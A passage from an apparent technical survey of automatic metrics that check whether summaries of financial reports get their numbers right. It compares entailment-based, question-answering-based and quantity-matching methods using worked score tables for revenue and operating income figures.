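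It is weak evidence of how often frontier models invent figures, because they are far larger and their developers train them on much broader material than a thousand similar financial examples. Li and Liu note that a larger model might lose less of its tendency to avoid inventing figures after fine-tuning, or might invent figures that fit the company better and are harder to detect. Testing this would require fine-tuning larger models on the same examples and giving them the same texts without figures.

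## Metrics that ask whether the source implies the summary

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion" entails "revenue grew", but not the other way round. A faithful summary is roughly one that its source entails, so researchers have built faithfulness metrics around entailment classifiers, models that estimate whether one text entails another.

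The best-known of these metrics are FactCC, SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck. None of them has a separate step for numbers, so they process "$410 million" like any other words. They can miss a wrong number because the classifier fails to detect it, because the classifier doesn't receive the right parts of the source together, or because high scores for the rest of the summary offset the low one.

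### How an entailment classifier works

A classifier learns from pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, that people have labelled. If the premise is "Revenue was $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025", then "Revenue exceeded $3 billion" is an entailment and "Revenue was $2.9 billion" is a contradiction. "Revenue exceeded forecasts" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. The classifier takes both texts together as input and outputs a probability for each label, such as 0.94 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.04 for neutral. Training adjusts the classifier until the right label usually gets the highest probability.

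Most faithfulness metrics use only the entailment probability, because the other two labels, contradiction and neutral, both mean that the source doesn't support the claim. A fabricated number can get either label. A claim of 18% growth contradicts a source that gives 12%, but it is neutral if the source gives no growth rate.

Classifiers trained on the usual pairs of single sentences do badly on whole documents. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a classifier gave an entailment probability of 0.91 to a three-sentence summary whose last sentence had no support in the source. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on standard pairs and tested it on sentences from summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, while guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is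 the average of the share of faithful items that a metric passes and the share of unfaithful items that it flags.

### FactCC: training on altered sentences

Kryściński and colleagues responded by making training data that looked more like summaries of news. Their metric, FactCC, learns from examples that a program produces in four steps:

1. It picks a sentence from a news article and labels it consistent.
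2. It paraphrases the sentence by translating it into another language and back, and labels the result consistent too.
3. It makes inconsistent versions by negating the sentence, swapping a pronoun, or replacing a name or number with another from the same article.
4. It randomly repeats or deletes some words, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy writing.

In one example, the program changes a lien of $12.6 million to $3.45 million. It made about a million examples, half of them inconsistent. The researchers used them to train BERT, an early language model from Google, to read a whole article and one summary sentence and label the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Balanced accuracy rose to 74.2%.

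The replacement number always comes from the same article, so FactCC learns from context mismatches, the most common numerical error in the 2024 hand count of financial summaries. But many of its training errors are probably cruder than real ones. The program picks the replacement at random and puts dates in the same group as all other numeric values, so it can turn an amount of money into a date. A classifier can detect that error without comparing the summary to the article. Reporting last year's operating income as this year's is a much subtler mistake.

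The training data also contains no deliberately invented values, such as 18% in place of 12%. It contains no derived numbers either, because every correct example restates a single sentence.

FactCC also judges each summary sentence by itself. Kryściński and colleagues note that it therefore misses errors that depend on several summary sentences, such as inconsistent times. Suppose a summary reads, "The company has published its results for fiscal 2024. Operating income was $410 million." The second sentence matches the source word for word, but the first makes it seem to describe fiscal 2024, when the source gives that figure for a different year.

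A second version of FactCC also highlights the words it classifies as wrong and the relevant passage of the article. Annotators who saw these highlights finished their checks 21% faster.

### SummaC: comparing sentence with sentence

SummaC keeps the ordinary classifier and changes what it reads. It splits the source and the summary into sentences and runs the classifier on every possible pair. The results form a matrix in which E_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps the highest probability, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best. It then averages these values over the N sentences of the summary:

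score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

For the summary that misled the classifier when it read the whole text, the three highest probabilities are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The unsupported sentence is now identifiable by its score of 0.04, and the average is 0.67.

A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, and a small trained layer turns these counts into a single score. On six sets of news summaries, the simple version reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%. Both need a threshold below which a summary counts as unfaithful, and Laban and colleagues chose a separate one for each dataset. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) found that the best threshold varies between datasets, so a company can't assume a published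 threshold will suit its own documents.

The scores below are for the earlier two-sentence source, in which revenue rises to $3.4 billion and operating income falls to $410 million. They are illustrative, not measured. The three middle columns assume a careful classifier, and the last column assumes one that mostly matches words.

| Summary | Entailed by sentence 1 (revenue) | Entailed by sentence 2 (operating income) | SummaC score | Score with word matching |
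|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. (Correct) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Revenue grew 18% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. (Fabricated number) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Operating income fell about 10% in fiscal 2025. (Correct derived number) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Operating income was $455 million in fiscal 2025. (Context mismatch) | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
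| Revenue was $3.4 million in fiscal 2025. (Scale error) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025. (Nothing else: omission) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the careful classifier catches three of the four faulty summaries, while a comparison of digits catches one. The word matcher catches none, because a sentence with one digit changed looks almost identical to its source.

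Even the careful classifier wrongly flags the derived number. It may do the calculation correctly, but the year is in the previous sentence, which SummaC gives to the classifier separately. The low score for the context mismatch is also partly luck, because the classifier doesn't see the year and the value together. The correct claim "Operating income was $410 million in fiscal 2025" would score low too, so the metric might not distinguish the right value from the wrong one.

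### How averaging hides an error

Each summary in the table has only one sentence, so averaging the sentence scores makes no difference. A longer summary can get a high average even when the classifier has given a low score to a sentence with a wrong number. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.865. A faithful summary whose ten sentences all score 0.85 would rank below that one. With a threshold of 0.5, six of the ten sentences would have to score 0.10 before the metric flagged the summary. Even a two-sentence summary with scores of 0.95 and 0.10 would pass, at 0.525.

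One remedy is to score the summary by its worst sentence, which here gives 0.10. When Laban and colleagues tried this, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% with averaging to 68.8%. This is limited evidence for averaging, because summaries in their datasets usually had three sentences or fewer, and for a one-sentence summary the minimum and the average are the same. Scoring each summary by its best sentence, which makes little sense as a way to find errors, gave 69.1%, slightly more than the minimum. These datasets therefore can't show which rule would work best for a ten-sentence financial summary with one wrong figure.

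A drawback of using the minimum is that if the classifier wrongly gives one sentence a low score, the whole summary gets a low score. If the classifier gave low scores to 5% of correct sentences, independently of one another, the minimum would flag 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries.

A harmonic mean is a compromise that gives low scores more weight. Katwe and colleagues use one to combine their separate scores for entities, relations and quantities, so that correct company names don't mask a fabricated deal value of $4.2 billion. For the ten sentences above, a harmonic mean would give 0.51 instead of 0.865. But someone correcting the summary needs the ten separate scores more than any combination of them, and both SummaC and AlignScore calculate these before averaging.

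### AlignScore: reading larger parts of the source

A metric can find support for a claim that depends on two source sentences only if its classifier receives them together. Laban and colleagues tested this by dividing the source into larger blocks. With two-sentence blocks, balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 72.1% to 72.5% for the simple version and from 74.4% to 74.7% for SummaC-Conv. Such blocks would help with the missing year in the worked example, since both source sentences would fall in one block. But the blocks didn't overlap, so sentences 2 and 3, for example, were never in the same block. Overlapping blocks would close that gap but require more comparisons.

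Whether still larger blocks help depends on the classifier's training data. A classifier trained only on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, fell from 70.3% with single source sentences to 57.4% with the whole source. One trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a collection built around contrasting evidence, rose from 72.1% to 73.1%.

AlignScore, from 2023, uses larger blocks and much broader training. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works. Its developers converted data from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase detection, fact verification and summarisation, into pairs of a context and a claim. They used 4.7 million pairs to train one model that estimates how well a context supports a claim. To score a summary, AlignScore:

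1. splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, and the summary into sentences
2. runs the model on every pair of chunk and sentence
3. keeps the highest score for each summary sentence
4. averages these scores.

A chunk of 350 tokens holds roughly 260 English words, which is enough for the two sentences in the worked example. Annual reports are much longer. Their management discussions averaged about 17,000 words in the 2024 hand count, or around 65 chunks. A table's "in thousands" note may be in a different chunk from the value it applies to, and then no single comparison would contain the evidence needed to check the scale.

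Keeping only the highest score is also riskier when the source is long. Suppose an unsupported sentence has a 1% chance of getting a wrongly high score from any one chunk. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of 65 chunks gives it a wrongly high score is 48%. Context mismatches are especially likely to score too high because the misplaced value does appear somewhere in the source. The highest score will tend to come from the passage that contains that value, and the score from the passage with the right value is then discarded.

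*Trust but Verify*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025), describes a metric called INFUSE that varies how much source text it uses to check each summary sentence. INFUSE adds source sentences step by step until it has the smallest context it needs. It also breaks long summary sentences into parts. This approach works better than fixed chunks when evidence is spread over several places, provided that the metric finds all the relevant sentences.

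### MiniCheck: learning to combine sentences

Showing a classifier two sentences together doesn't guarantee that it will combine them. *MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models on examples in which they have to. Its main method starts from a claim and works backwards:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences, which gives a supported example.
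4. GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the sentences. If the rest no longer supports the claim, this gives an unsupported example.

For the claim that operating income fell in fiscal 2025, the two sentences could be "All figures are for fiscal 2025" and "Operating income fell to $410 million". If either sentence is missing, the document no longer supports the whole claim. The same claim therefore appears with both labels, and the model can learn which label is correct only by checking the document's details.

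Another set of examples starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a passage, and the researchers delete one sentence from it at a time and check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers trained their best model, which has 770 million parameters, on these and 21,000 standard entailment pairs. It came within a point of GPT-4's balanced accuracy on ten datasets, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

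MiniCheck gives each summary sentence a score between 0 and 1 and accepts the sentence if the score is above 0.5. Because it gives one verdict per sentence and doesn't average them, a wrong sentence stays visible in a long summary. Reporting only the share of supported sentences can still obscure the error, since nine out of ten looks like a good result.

MiniCheck's verdict doesn't identify the error within a sentence. "Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion, while operating income fell to $455 million" contains three values, and if one were wrong, MiniCheck would at best reject the whole sentence. Splitting the sentence into separate claims would isolate the wrong one, but in the paper's tests, splitting lowered the best model's average balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 73.3%.

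MiniCheck is better suited than SummaC to checking the claim that operating income fell about 10% in fiscal 2025, because it can combine the year from one sentence with the two amounts from the other. It still has to calculate the percentage, and its training method has no step aimed at arithmetic. The training documents were also short, averaging fewer than 200 words. According to the paper, its benchmark doesn't require models to combine evidence from distant parts of a document, but checking claims against an annual report often does.

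*FactCG* (2025) extends the idea with training examples that link several facts in a chain. Removing these examples from one version lowered its average score on 11 datasets by 1.85 points. Its score fell by 8 points on summaries of CNN articles but rose by 1.35 on one other dataset. The examples therefore seem to help with some texts much more than others, and these scores don't show how much they help with numbers.

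### Whether the classifiers understand quantities

Better access to the source helps little if the classifier can't handle the numbers in it. In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) tested nine entailment models on five sets of text pairs involving quantities. On average, the models did no better than always choosing the most common label. The strongest, OpenAI's first GPT model, beat that baseline by 5.8 points.

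One set tested derived numbers, which have to be calculated from the premise. In a typical premise, Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake. The hypothesis gave either the correct remainder, 18 dollars, or a wrong one. None of the trained neural models scored above 50.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Q-REAS, a simple program the researchers wrote to extract quantities and search for equations linking them, scored 71.5%.

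In another test, the researchers took news sentences that the premise supported and changed a number, for example from 79 deaths to 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original pairs to 51.2% on the changed ones, while Q-REAS's rose from 75.4% to 98.1%. The researchers conclude that GPT relied on wording instead of numerical reasoning.

GPT does better when judged as a faithfulness metric, which would treat sentences labeled "neutral" as unsupported. About 43% of its errors on the changed pairs were "neutral" labels. If those labels count as detections, GPT caught about 72% of the changed numbers, but it also rejected 28% of the correct sentences.

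These models are old, but later classifiers have had similar trouble. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore's score could depend on how a number was written. They gave it a source that put the elevation of the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 feet. It scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and the same claim without the comma, "2000 ft", at 0.02.

Rules that compare numbers literally have the same weakness. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in farm machinery manuals, tested a rule-based check that caught every altered number and unit. But the check also wrongly flagged 38% of the edits that kept the meaning, including every change to a thousands separator.

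#### Training on number edits

Wang and colleagues tried to correct AlignScore's weakness through training. They took claims that their sources supported and had a language model edit the numbers. Rewriting "100" as "one hundred" produced a new supported claim, and changing it to "101" produced an unsupported one. They trained the classifier on a mixture that included these examples, in which a large change in spelling can keep the value the same and a one-digit change can make the claim unsupported. After this training, the classifier gave the claim with "2000 ft" a score of 0.86.

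On a test set of such edits, AlignScore reached an AUC of 86.4%. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A new model with cleaner training data reached 88.0%, and adding the edited names and numbers to that data raised this to 91.8%. Most of the gain came from the edits, but the test used the same kind of edits as the training, so the gain on real summaries could be smaller.

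The newest test shows that a classifier trained to catch errors in units can still reject correct values given in different units. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) trained a classifier to recognise errors in units, scale and relations, using 1,500 pairs of sentences based on scientific papers. It did well on new pairs of the same kind. But when Zhang rewrote correct summaries with equivalent units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C or 500 mmol/L for 0.5 mol/L, the share that the classifier accepted fell from 96.7% to 36.5%. A financial summary that gives $3,400 million as $3.4 billion poses a similar problem.

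Zhang then generated extra training pairs with a program that converts units, and accuracy on the rewritten sentences rose to 98.2%. The program's conversion rules also produced the test sentences. The classifier can therefore learn a known set of conversions, which would be useful to a company whose reports follow fixed conventions, but the result doesn't show whether it could handle a unit that was missing from its training.

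Numerical claims remain difficult even for systems designed to check them. Most entries in CheckThat!, a 2025 competition on checking such claims, treated the task as three-way entailment. Zhang reports that they scored below 0.57 on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1. The claims came with evidence from outside sources, so the task differed from checking a summary against one document.

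### Missing figures

These metrics would miss omissions even if they read numbers better, because they test whether the source implies the summary and so check only what the summary includes. In the worked example, the summary that reports higher revenue but leaves out the fall in operating income scores 0.97, the same as a correct summary.

Averaging sentence scores can reward a summary for leaving out a correct sentence. Suppose a summary contains the sentence on revenue and a second correct sentence, "Operating income fell about 10% in fiscal 2025". With the illustrative SummaC scores of 0.97 for the first and 0.20 for the second, the summary averages 0.585. Deleting the second sentence raises the score to 0.97. A company that used SummaC to choose between the two versions would pick the one that omits the fall in operating income.

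The same classifier can check for omissions if someone first lists the facts a reader needs. The summary becomes the premise, and each fact becomes a hypothesis. If a summary covers only revenue, for example, it doesn't entail "Operating income fell to $410 million," so that fact would fail the check.

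## Metrics that ask questions and compare the answers

Several metrics turn a summary into questions, answer them from the source and compare those answers with the summary. If a summary says revenue grew 18%, for example, one question might be "How much did revenue grow?", to be answered from the annual report. A question can single out one number, whereas an entailment classifier usually scores a whole sentence.

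That should make these metrics good at checking quantities. But the four best-known ones, FEQA, QAGS, QuestEval and QAFactEval, don't convert the answers into numbers before comparing them, so they can treat a huge error and a small one alike.

### From a summary to a score

Durmus, He and Diab, in *FEQA*, check each summary sentence in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases as expected answers, such as "1958" in "Sally was born in 1958".
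2. A language model writes a question for each one, here "When was Sally born?"
3. A second model, the reading model, looks for a passage in the source that answers the question.
4. The program compares this passage with the expected answer and averages the results over all questions.

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduced QAGS, which works in much the same way. Its reading model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. QAGS generates up to 100 questions per summary, drops those that the summary doesn't answer and keeps the 20 most probable.

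Both metrics compare answers by word overlap, using a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the first answer + words in the second)

The table applies this to the worked example, with one question per summary. It assumes that the reading model finds the right value whenever the source states one.

| Summary | Question | Answer in the summary | Answer in the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
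| Correct | By how much did revenue grow? | 12% | 12% | 1 |
| Fabricated number | By how much did revenue grow? | 18% | 12% | 0 |
| Correct derived number | By how much did operating income fall? | about 10% | (none) | 0 |
| Context mismatch | What was operating income in fiscal 2025? | $455 million | $410 million | 0.5 |
| Scale error | What was revenue in fiscal 2025? | $3.4 million | $3.4 billion | 0.5 |
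| Omission | By how much did revenue grow? | 12% | 12% | 1 |

The question about growth catches the fabricated 18%. But the metric penalizes a thousandfold error no more than an 11% error, because "$3.4 million" and "$3.4 billion" share one of their two words, as do "$455 million" and "$410 million". The derived number gets 0 although it is right, because the reading model can only copy passages from the source, and 10% doesn't appear there.

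Formatting also changes the score. "18%" against "12%" gets 0, but "18 percent" against "12 percent" gets 0.5. The equal amounts "$3,400 million" and "$3.4 billion" get 0, a lower score than the thousandfold error gets. If the program deletes punctuation before comparing answers, "$34 billion" and "$3.4 billion" become identical and get 1. Averaging over many questions then reduces any remaining penalty, as it does in SummaC.

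The reading model makes mistakes too. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions and answers by hand and found that the reading model behaved correctly in 78% of cases. In 16%, F1 penalised a correct answer for its wording. In a similar check of QAGS, using 400 questions on one-sentence news summaries, the reading model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary. It is therefore likely to make more mistakes when the source is long.

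These checks cover every kind of answer. The main results for all four metrics combine numbers with names, places and other facts, so they don't show how many wrong numbers the metrics caught.

### Questions drawn from the source

FEQA and QAGS can't notice an omission, because they ask only about what the summary contains. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions drawn from the source. Their metric has two parts:

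- Precision is the average F1 over the questions drawn from the summary.
- Recall is the weighted share of the questions drawn from the source that the summary answers.

In this metric, recall refers to the source's content, not to the share of errors that a detector flags. In full, it is

recall = Σ W(q) × (1 − u(q)) / Σ W(q)

where W(q) is the estimated importance of question q and u(q) is the reading model's probability that the summary doesn't answer it. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

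The weights come from a classifier that learned which questions human-written news summaries tend to answer. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge that importance depends on the reader, since a buyer and a seller may want different facts from the same contract. An investor could replace the weights with ones that favour questions about profit.

Recall has a serious flaw for numbers, because a summary gets credit for answering a question even if its answer is wrong. Scialom and colleagues chose this rule so that a summary wouldn't lose credit for writing "ACL" where the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". They rely on precision to catch wrong answers.

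Suppose the source yields five equally important questions, one for each of its figures: revenue in both years, revenue growth and operating income in both years. If the summary yields one question per figure, the scores are:

| Summary | Precision | Recall | QuestEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12% to $3.4 billion. | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus "Operating income fell to $410 million." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
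| The same, plus "Operating income fell to $455 million." | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

QuestEval does penalise the omission, but it scores the summary with the wrong operating income above the one that leaves operating income out, because the wrong figure gets almost as much credit as the right one. For checking faithfulness alone, the precision part is a better choice than the combined score. On one set of news summaries, its correlation with human ratings of consistency was 0.465, compared with 0.42 for the combined score.

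### Testing each component

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tried several versions of each step and combined the best ones. They then changed one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on the SummaC benchmark of news summaries:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full QAFactEval | 77.5% |
| Questions about named entities only | 66.4% |
| A different question writer (T5-base) | 67.0% |
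| A different reading model | 75.7% to 77.4% |
| Exact match between answers | 68.4% |
| Word-overlap F1 between answers | 71.7% |
| No penalty for unanswerable questions | 72.1% |

The choice of questions and the method of comparing answers mattered a lot, while the choice of reading model made little difference. On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric tested.

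The penalty for unanswerable questions matters especially for context mismatches. "Operating income was $455 million in fiscal 2025" can also produce the question "What was $455 million in fiscal 2025?", with "operating income" as the expected answer. A reading model that has to give an answer will probably copy "operating income" from the source, giving the false claim a perfect score. QAFactEval first estimates whether the source answers the question, and gives 0 if it doesn't. Since nothing in the source was $455 million in fiscal 2025, this check should catch the error.

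QAFactEval also replaces F1 with a version of LERC, a model trained on 40,000 human ratings of how similar two answers are. Deutsch and Roth (2022) found in *Benchmarking Answer Verification Methods for Question Answering-Based Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that LERC's advantage over F1 came from recognising paraphrases with no words in common, such as "paramedics" and "emergency responders", which is a different skill from telling million from billion. They also found that comparing answers better didn't always produce a better metric. This fits the results of Fabbri and colleagues, in which the original LERC scored 71.8%, about the same as F1, and only versions built on stronger language models reached 77%.

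### How a question can hide an error

A short question may have several right answers. The source gives two values for operating income, so the reading model could answer "What was operating income?" with either $410 million or $455 million. If it picks $455 million, the metric passes the summary with the context mismatch and fails a correct one.

In one QAGS example, a rugby team had extended its unbeaten run to six matches. The generated question was "How many matches did they win?", and the answer from both the source and the summary was "six matches". The summary also described an unbeaten run, so the matching answers did not hide an error. But an unbeaten run can include draws, so if the summary had wrongly said that the team won six matches, the answers would still have matched and the metric would have missed the error.

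Adding details from the summary to a question makes it more specific, but can also carry over the summary's errors. From the summary sentence "Revenue grew 18% to $3.4 billion in fiscal 2025", a model might generate the question "To what amount did revenue grow by 18% in fiscal 2025?" If the source reports the $3.4 billion but not 18% growth, a careful reading model finds no answer, and the correct $3.4 billion gets 0. The metric rightly lowers the summary's overall score, but it marks both numbers as wrong when only the 18% is.

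Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) measured this effect in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAFactEval accepted 92.8% of correct phrases when the question contained no error from the summary, but only 65.4% when the question contained something that the article didn't support.

Kamoi and colleagues also tested a simple rule that marks a word as wrong if it doesn't occur in the source, much like the digit comparison in the worked example. The rule located errors better than QuestEval and QAFactEval on all three datasets, although the question-based metrics sometimes did better at judging whole summaries. But like the digit comparison, the rule would miss context mismatches.

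Better questions may not be enough. Annotators wrote 2,186 questions of different lengths for the same experiment, and neither the short nor the long ones did better than the questions QAFactEval generates automatically. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that requires knowing in advance which phrases are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment metrics instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues call question-based metrics the most effective tools for assessing factual consistency, but note their cost and their dependence on good questions. Someone who has to correct a report with dozens of figures has a strong reason to be cautious about these metrics, because they have trouble locating errors.

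### Comparing answers as numbers

A program could convert each answer into a value and a unit before comparing them. "$3.4 billion" and "$3,400 million" would both become 3,400,000,000 dollars, while "$3.4 million" would become 3,400,000. The program would accept the summary's value s if

|s − v| / |v| ≤ t

where v is the source's value and t is the tolerance. This would catch the scale error and stop penalising equivalent formats.

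*DROP* (2019), a benchmark of questions that often require arithmetic, uses a simpler rule that sets F1 to 0 if the numbers in two answers differ, even if other words match. Comparing "$455 million" with "$410 million" then gives 0 instead of 0.5. However, the rule misses the difference between "$3.4 million" and "$3.4 billion" unless the program treats "million" and "billion" as part of the number.

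The tolerance needs as much care as the units. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a test of knowledge about nuclear science, calls for numbers without units and accepts errors up to 15%. Those rules would accept $455 million when the correct answer is $410 million and, with the units removed, $3.4 million when it is $3.4 billion. The scoring code also can't parse commas, so it would mark "3,400" wrong.

Many chart-reading benchmarks accept answers within 5% of the correct value. *ChartAgent* (2025) defends this partly on the grounds that people can't read exact values off a chart, but that reason doesn't apply to a number printed in a report. A 5% tolerance, which Katwe and colleagues also use, would accept 1925 for the year 2025. A stricter program would require years to match exactly and accept other values only if they match the source's number exactly or round it correctly.

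Even a perfect comparison of numbers depends on the earlier steps. If the reading model returns last year's operating income, the program will compare the wrong value. The program also can't check "about 10%" unless an earlier step calculates the fall from the two amounts, and it can't check a number that no question covers. In the datasets that Kamoi and colleagues used, about 26% of the wrong words were outside the names and noun phrases from which these metrics make questions.

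### Question answering by large language models

*QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for languages with few resources, still uses the older metrics QAGS and QuestEval. Newer methods use a large language model for the separate steps, or don't use questions at all.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts one model to write the questions and answer them. The model writes 6 to 12 questions from the source to test coverage and 4 to 10 from the summary to test consistency. These limits are low for financial documents. In the 2024 hand count, the sources averaged 480 numbers and the Claude models' summaries averaged 11, which would leave many figures without their own question.

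LongSumEval uses a large language model to find the answers but compares them by matching words or by measuring the general similarity of their meaning. It gives no credit to a pair that scores 0.6 or less. With word-overlap F1, "$3.4 million" against "$3.4 billion" scores 0.5 and fails, as it should. But the same error can pass in a longer answer. "$3.4 million in fiscal 2025" against "$3.4 billion in fiscal 2025" shares four of five words and scores 0.8.

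Another weakness is that the coverage score, as in QuestEval, counts a question as answered even if the answer is wrong. The prompt also restricts the model to what the source explicitly states, so a model that could easily work out the 10% fall may mark the question as unanswerable.

Nguyen and colleagues also use the results to correct summaries. They give the summariser the questions its summary left unanswered and the source's answers where the two texts disagree. Among summaries with low consistency, this raised the average consistency score by 28% to 47%, depending on the dataset. These gains may overstate the effect because the same metric guided the corrections and measured the improvement. If the reading model picked $455 million from the source, the feedback could lead the summariser to replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

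A language model could also compare the two answers. It would probably treat $3,400 million and $3.4 billion as equal. However, *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model evaluators often overestimate faithfulness, while exact matching underestimates it. Pawar and colleagues use no questions and instead have GPT-4.1 check a financial summary against the source and a list of the source's key facts.

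To detect omissions, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose changing the source instead of asking questions about it. They replace one fact in the source, keep the summary fixed and measure how much the summary's probability under a language model falls. Changing operating income from "$410 million" to "$430 million" should lower the probability more for a summary that reports the figure than for one that omits it. They tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary covered a given fact and the other left it out. The drop in probability was a useful signal, but it also depended on how the summary worded the fact, so a small drop doesn't prove that a figure is missing.

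## Metrics that extract the numbers and match them to the source

Another group of metrics works on the numbers directly. A program lists the quantities in the summary and the source, then looks for a source quantity that supports each one in the summary. The digit comparison in the worked example is the simplest version, and it caught only one of the four faulty summaries. Better versions go through five steps:

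1. Find the quantities in both texts.
2. Convert them to a common format and unit.
3. Attach each one to what it measures, whom it concerns and its period.
4. Match the summary's quantities to the source's, allowing for rounding and calculation.
5. Turn the matches into a score.

Most of the difficulty is in linking each number to what it describes and matching it to the source. A program that ignores context will accept last year's profit as this year's, and one that matches too loosely will find a match in a long report for almost any number.

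### HERMAN, an early quantity checker

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, built HERMAN, a system that checks quantities in news summaries. They chose quantities partly because readers may not notice an invented number unless it is wildly wrong. In one example, an article describes a volcano that has just erupted and that killed more than a dozen people in 2014. The summary says the new eruption killed at least 11.

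HERMAN is trained on XSum, the set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. A language-processing tool finds seven types of quantity: dates, times, percentages, amounts of money, measurements, ordinals and plain counts. The original summaries serve as examples of verified quantities. To make unverified examples, a program replaces the quantities with random ones of the same type from the article. Because the types match, these errors are closer to real context mismatches than FactCC's, which can replace an amount of money with a date.

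The trained model labels each quantity, and the summary as a whole, as verified or unverified. It found 71% of the planted quantities, and 75% of its flags were right.

The examples of verified quantities are less reliable. About 55% of XSum summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the test summaries contain one that also appears in the article. Some of the other quantities are paraphrases, but some have no support, and HERMAN learns to accept both.

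Zhao and colleagues used HERMAN to choose summaries rather than grade them. When a summariser produces several candidates for one article, HERMAN picks the one with the best verification score. The chosen summaries overlapped slightly more with the journalists' summaries, and people preferred them in a small preliminary study. But this method can't help if all the candidates contain the same wrong number.

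### Finding quantities and converting units

The way a metric finds numbers affects its result. Cao and colleagues used a search pattern for digits with optional commas and decimals, and excluded dates and names such as "COVID-19". Those exclusions suit a count of financial figures, but a checker that ignores dates can't catch a wrong year. A pattern for digits also misses "a dozen" and "doubled". Katwe and colleagues combine search patterns with a language tool that recognises dates, money and measurements, but they acknowledge that their metric can't verify a figure if the source describes the change only as "doubled".

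The program then converts the quantities to common units using a unit registry, a table of units and conversion factors. The conversion exposes scale errors and keeps the program from flagging quantities that differ only in format.

Some conversions require context beyond the number and its unit. A blood glucose level of 126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L, but a cholesterol level of 126 mg/dL is about 3.3 mmol/L, because the two molecules have different weights. Katwe and colleagues leave conversions that depend on the substance to future work. A registry also can't account for a table being in thousands of dollars unless the program has connected the note above the table to the value in the cell.

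### Attaching a number to what it measures

The $455 million in the worked example passes any check that compares only values, because the source contains it. *From Table to Cell* (2026) gives a similar case from question answering. The correct answer was "Lionel Messi, 25", but a model's answer of "Karim Benzema, 25" got full marks on a score based on numbers.

Katwe and colleagues attach a context anchor to each quantity, either the noun phrase it belongs to or the nearest name. An anchor can distinguish an acquisition price of $4.2 billion from annual revenue of $4.2 billion. However, their metric uses anchors only to break ties, when a number in the summary matches several in the source. In the worked example, $455 million appears only once in the source, so the metric passes the number without using its anchor.

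Making the anchor compulsory wouldn't catch this error either, because only the year is wrong. The anchor would also need to include the period.

Compulsory anchors would also cause false alarms when a summary uses different words for the same thing, such as "operating profit" for "operating income". Katwe and colleagues had this problem with names in a medical example, where their entity score was lower for a good summary that used synonyms such as "heart attack" (0.272) than for one that invented conditions (0.298). After they added a medical dictionary that links synonyms, the good summary scored 0.470 and the bad one 0.345. A financial checker would need a similar dictionary for the line items in a company's accounts.

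#### Checking against table cells

Tables make a number's context easier to find, because the row and column headings usually show what the number measures and for which period. For example, $455 million might be in the row "Operating income" and the column "Fiscal 2024". A program that compares a summary's claim with both the number and its headings can catch a wrong year.

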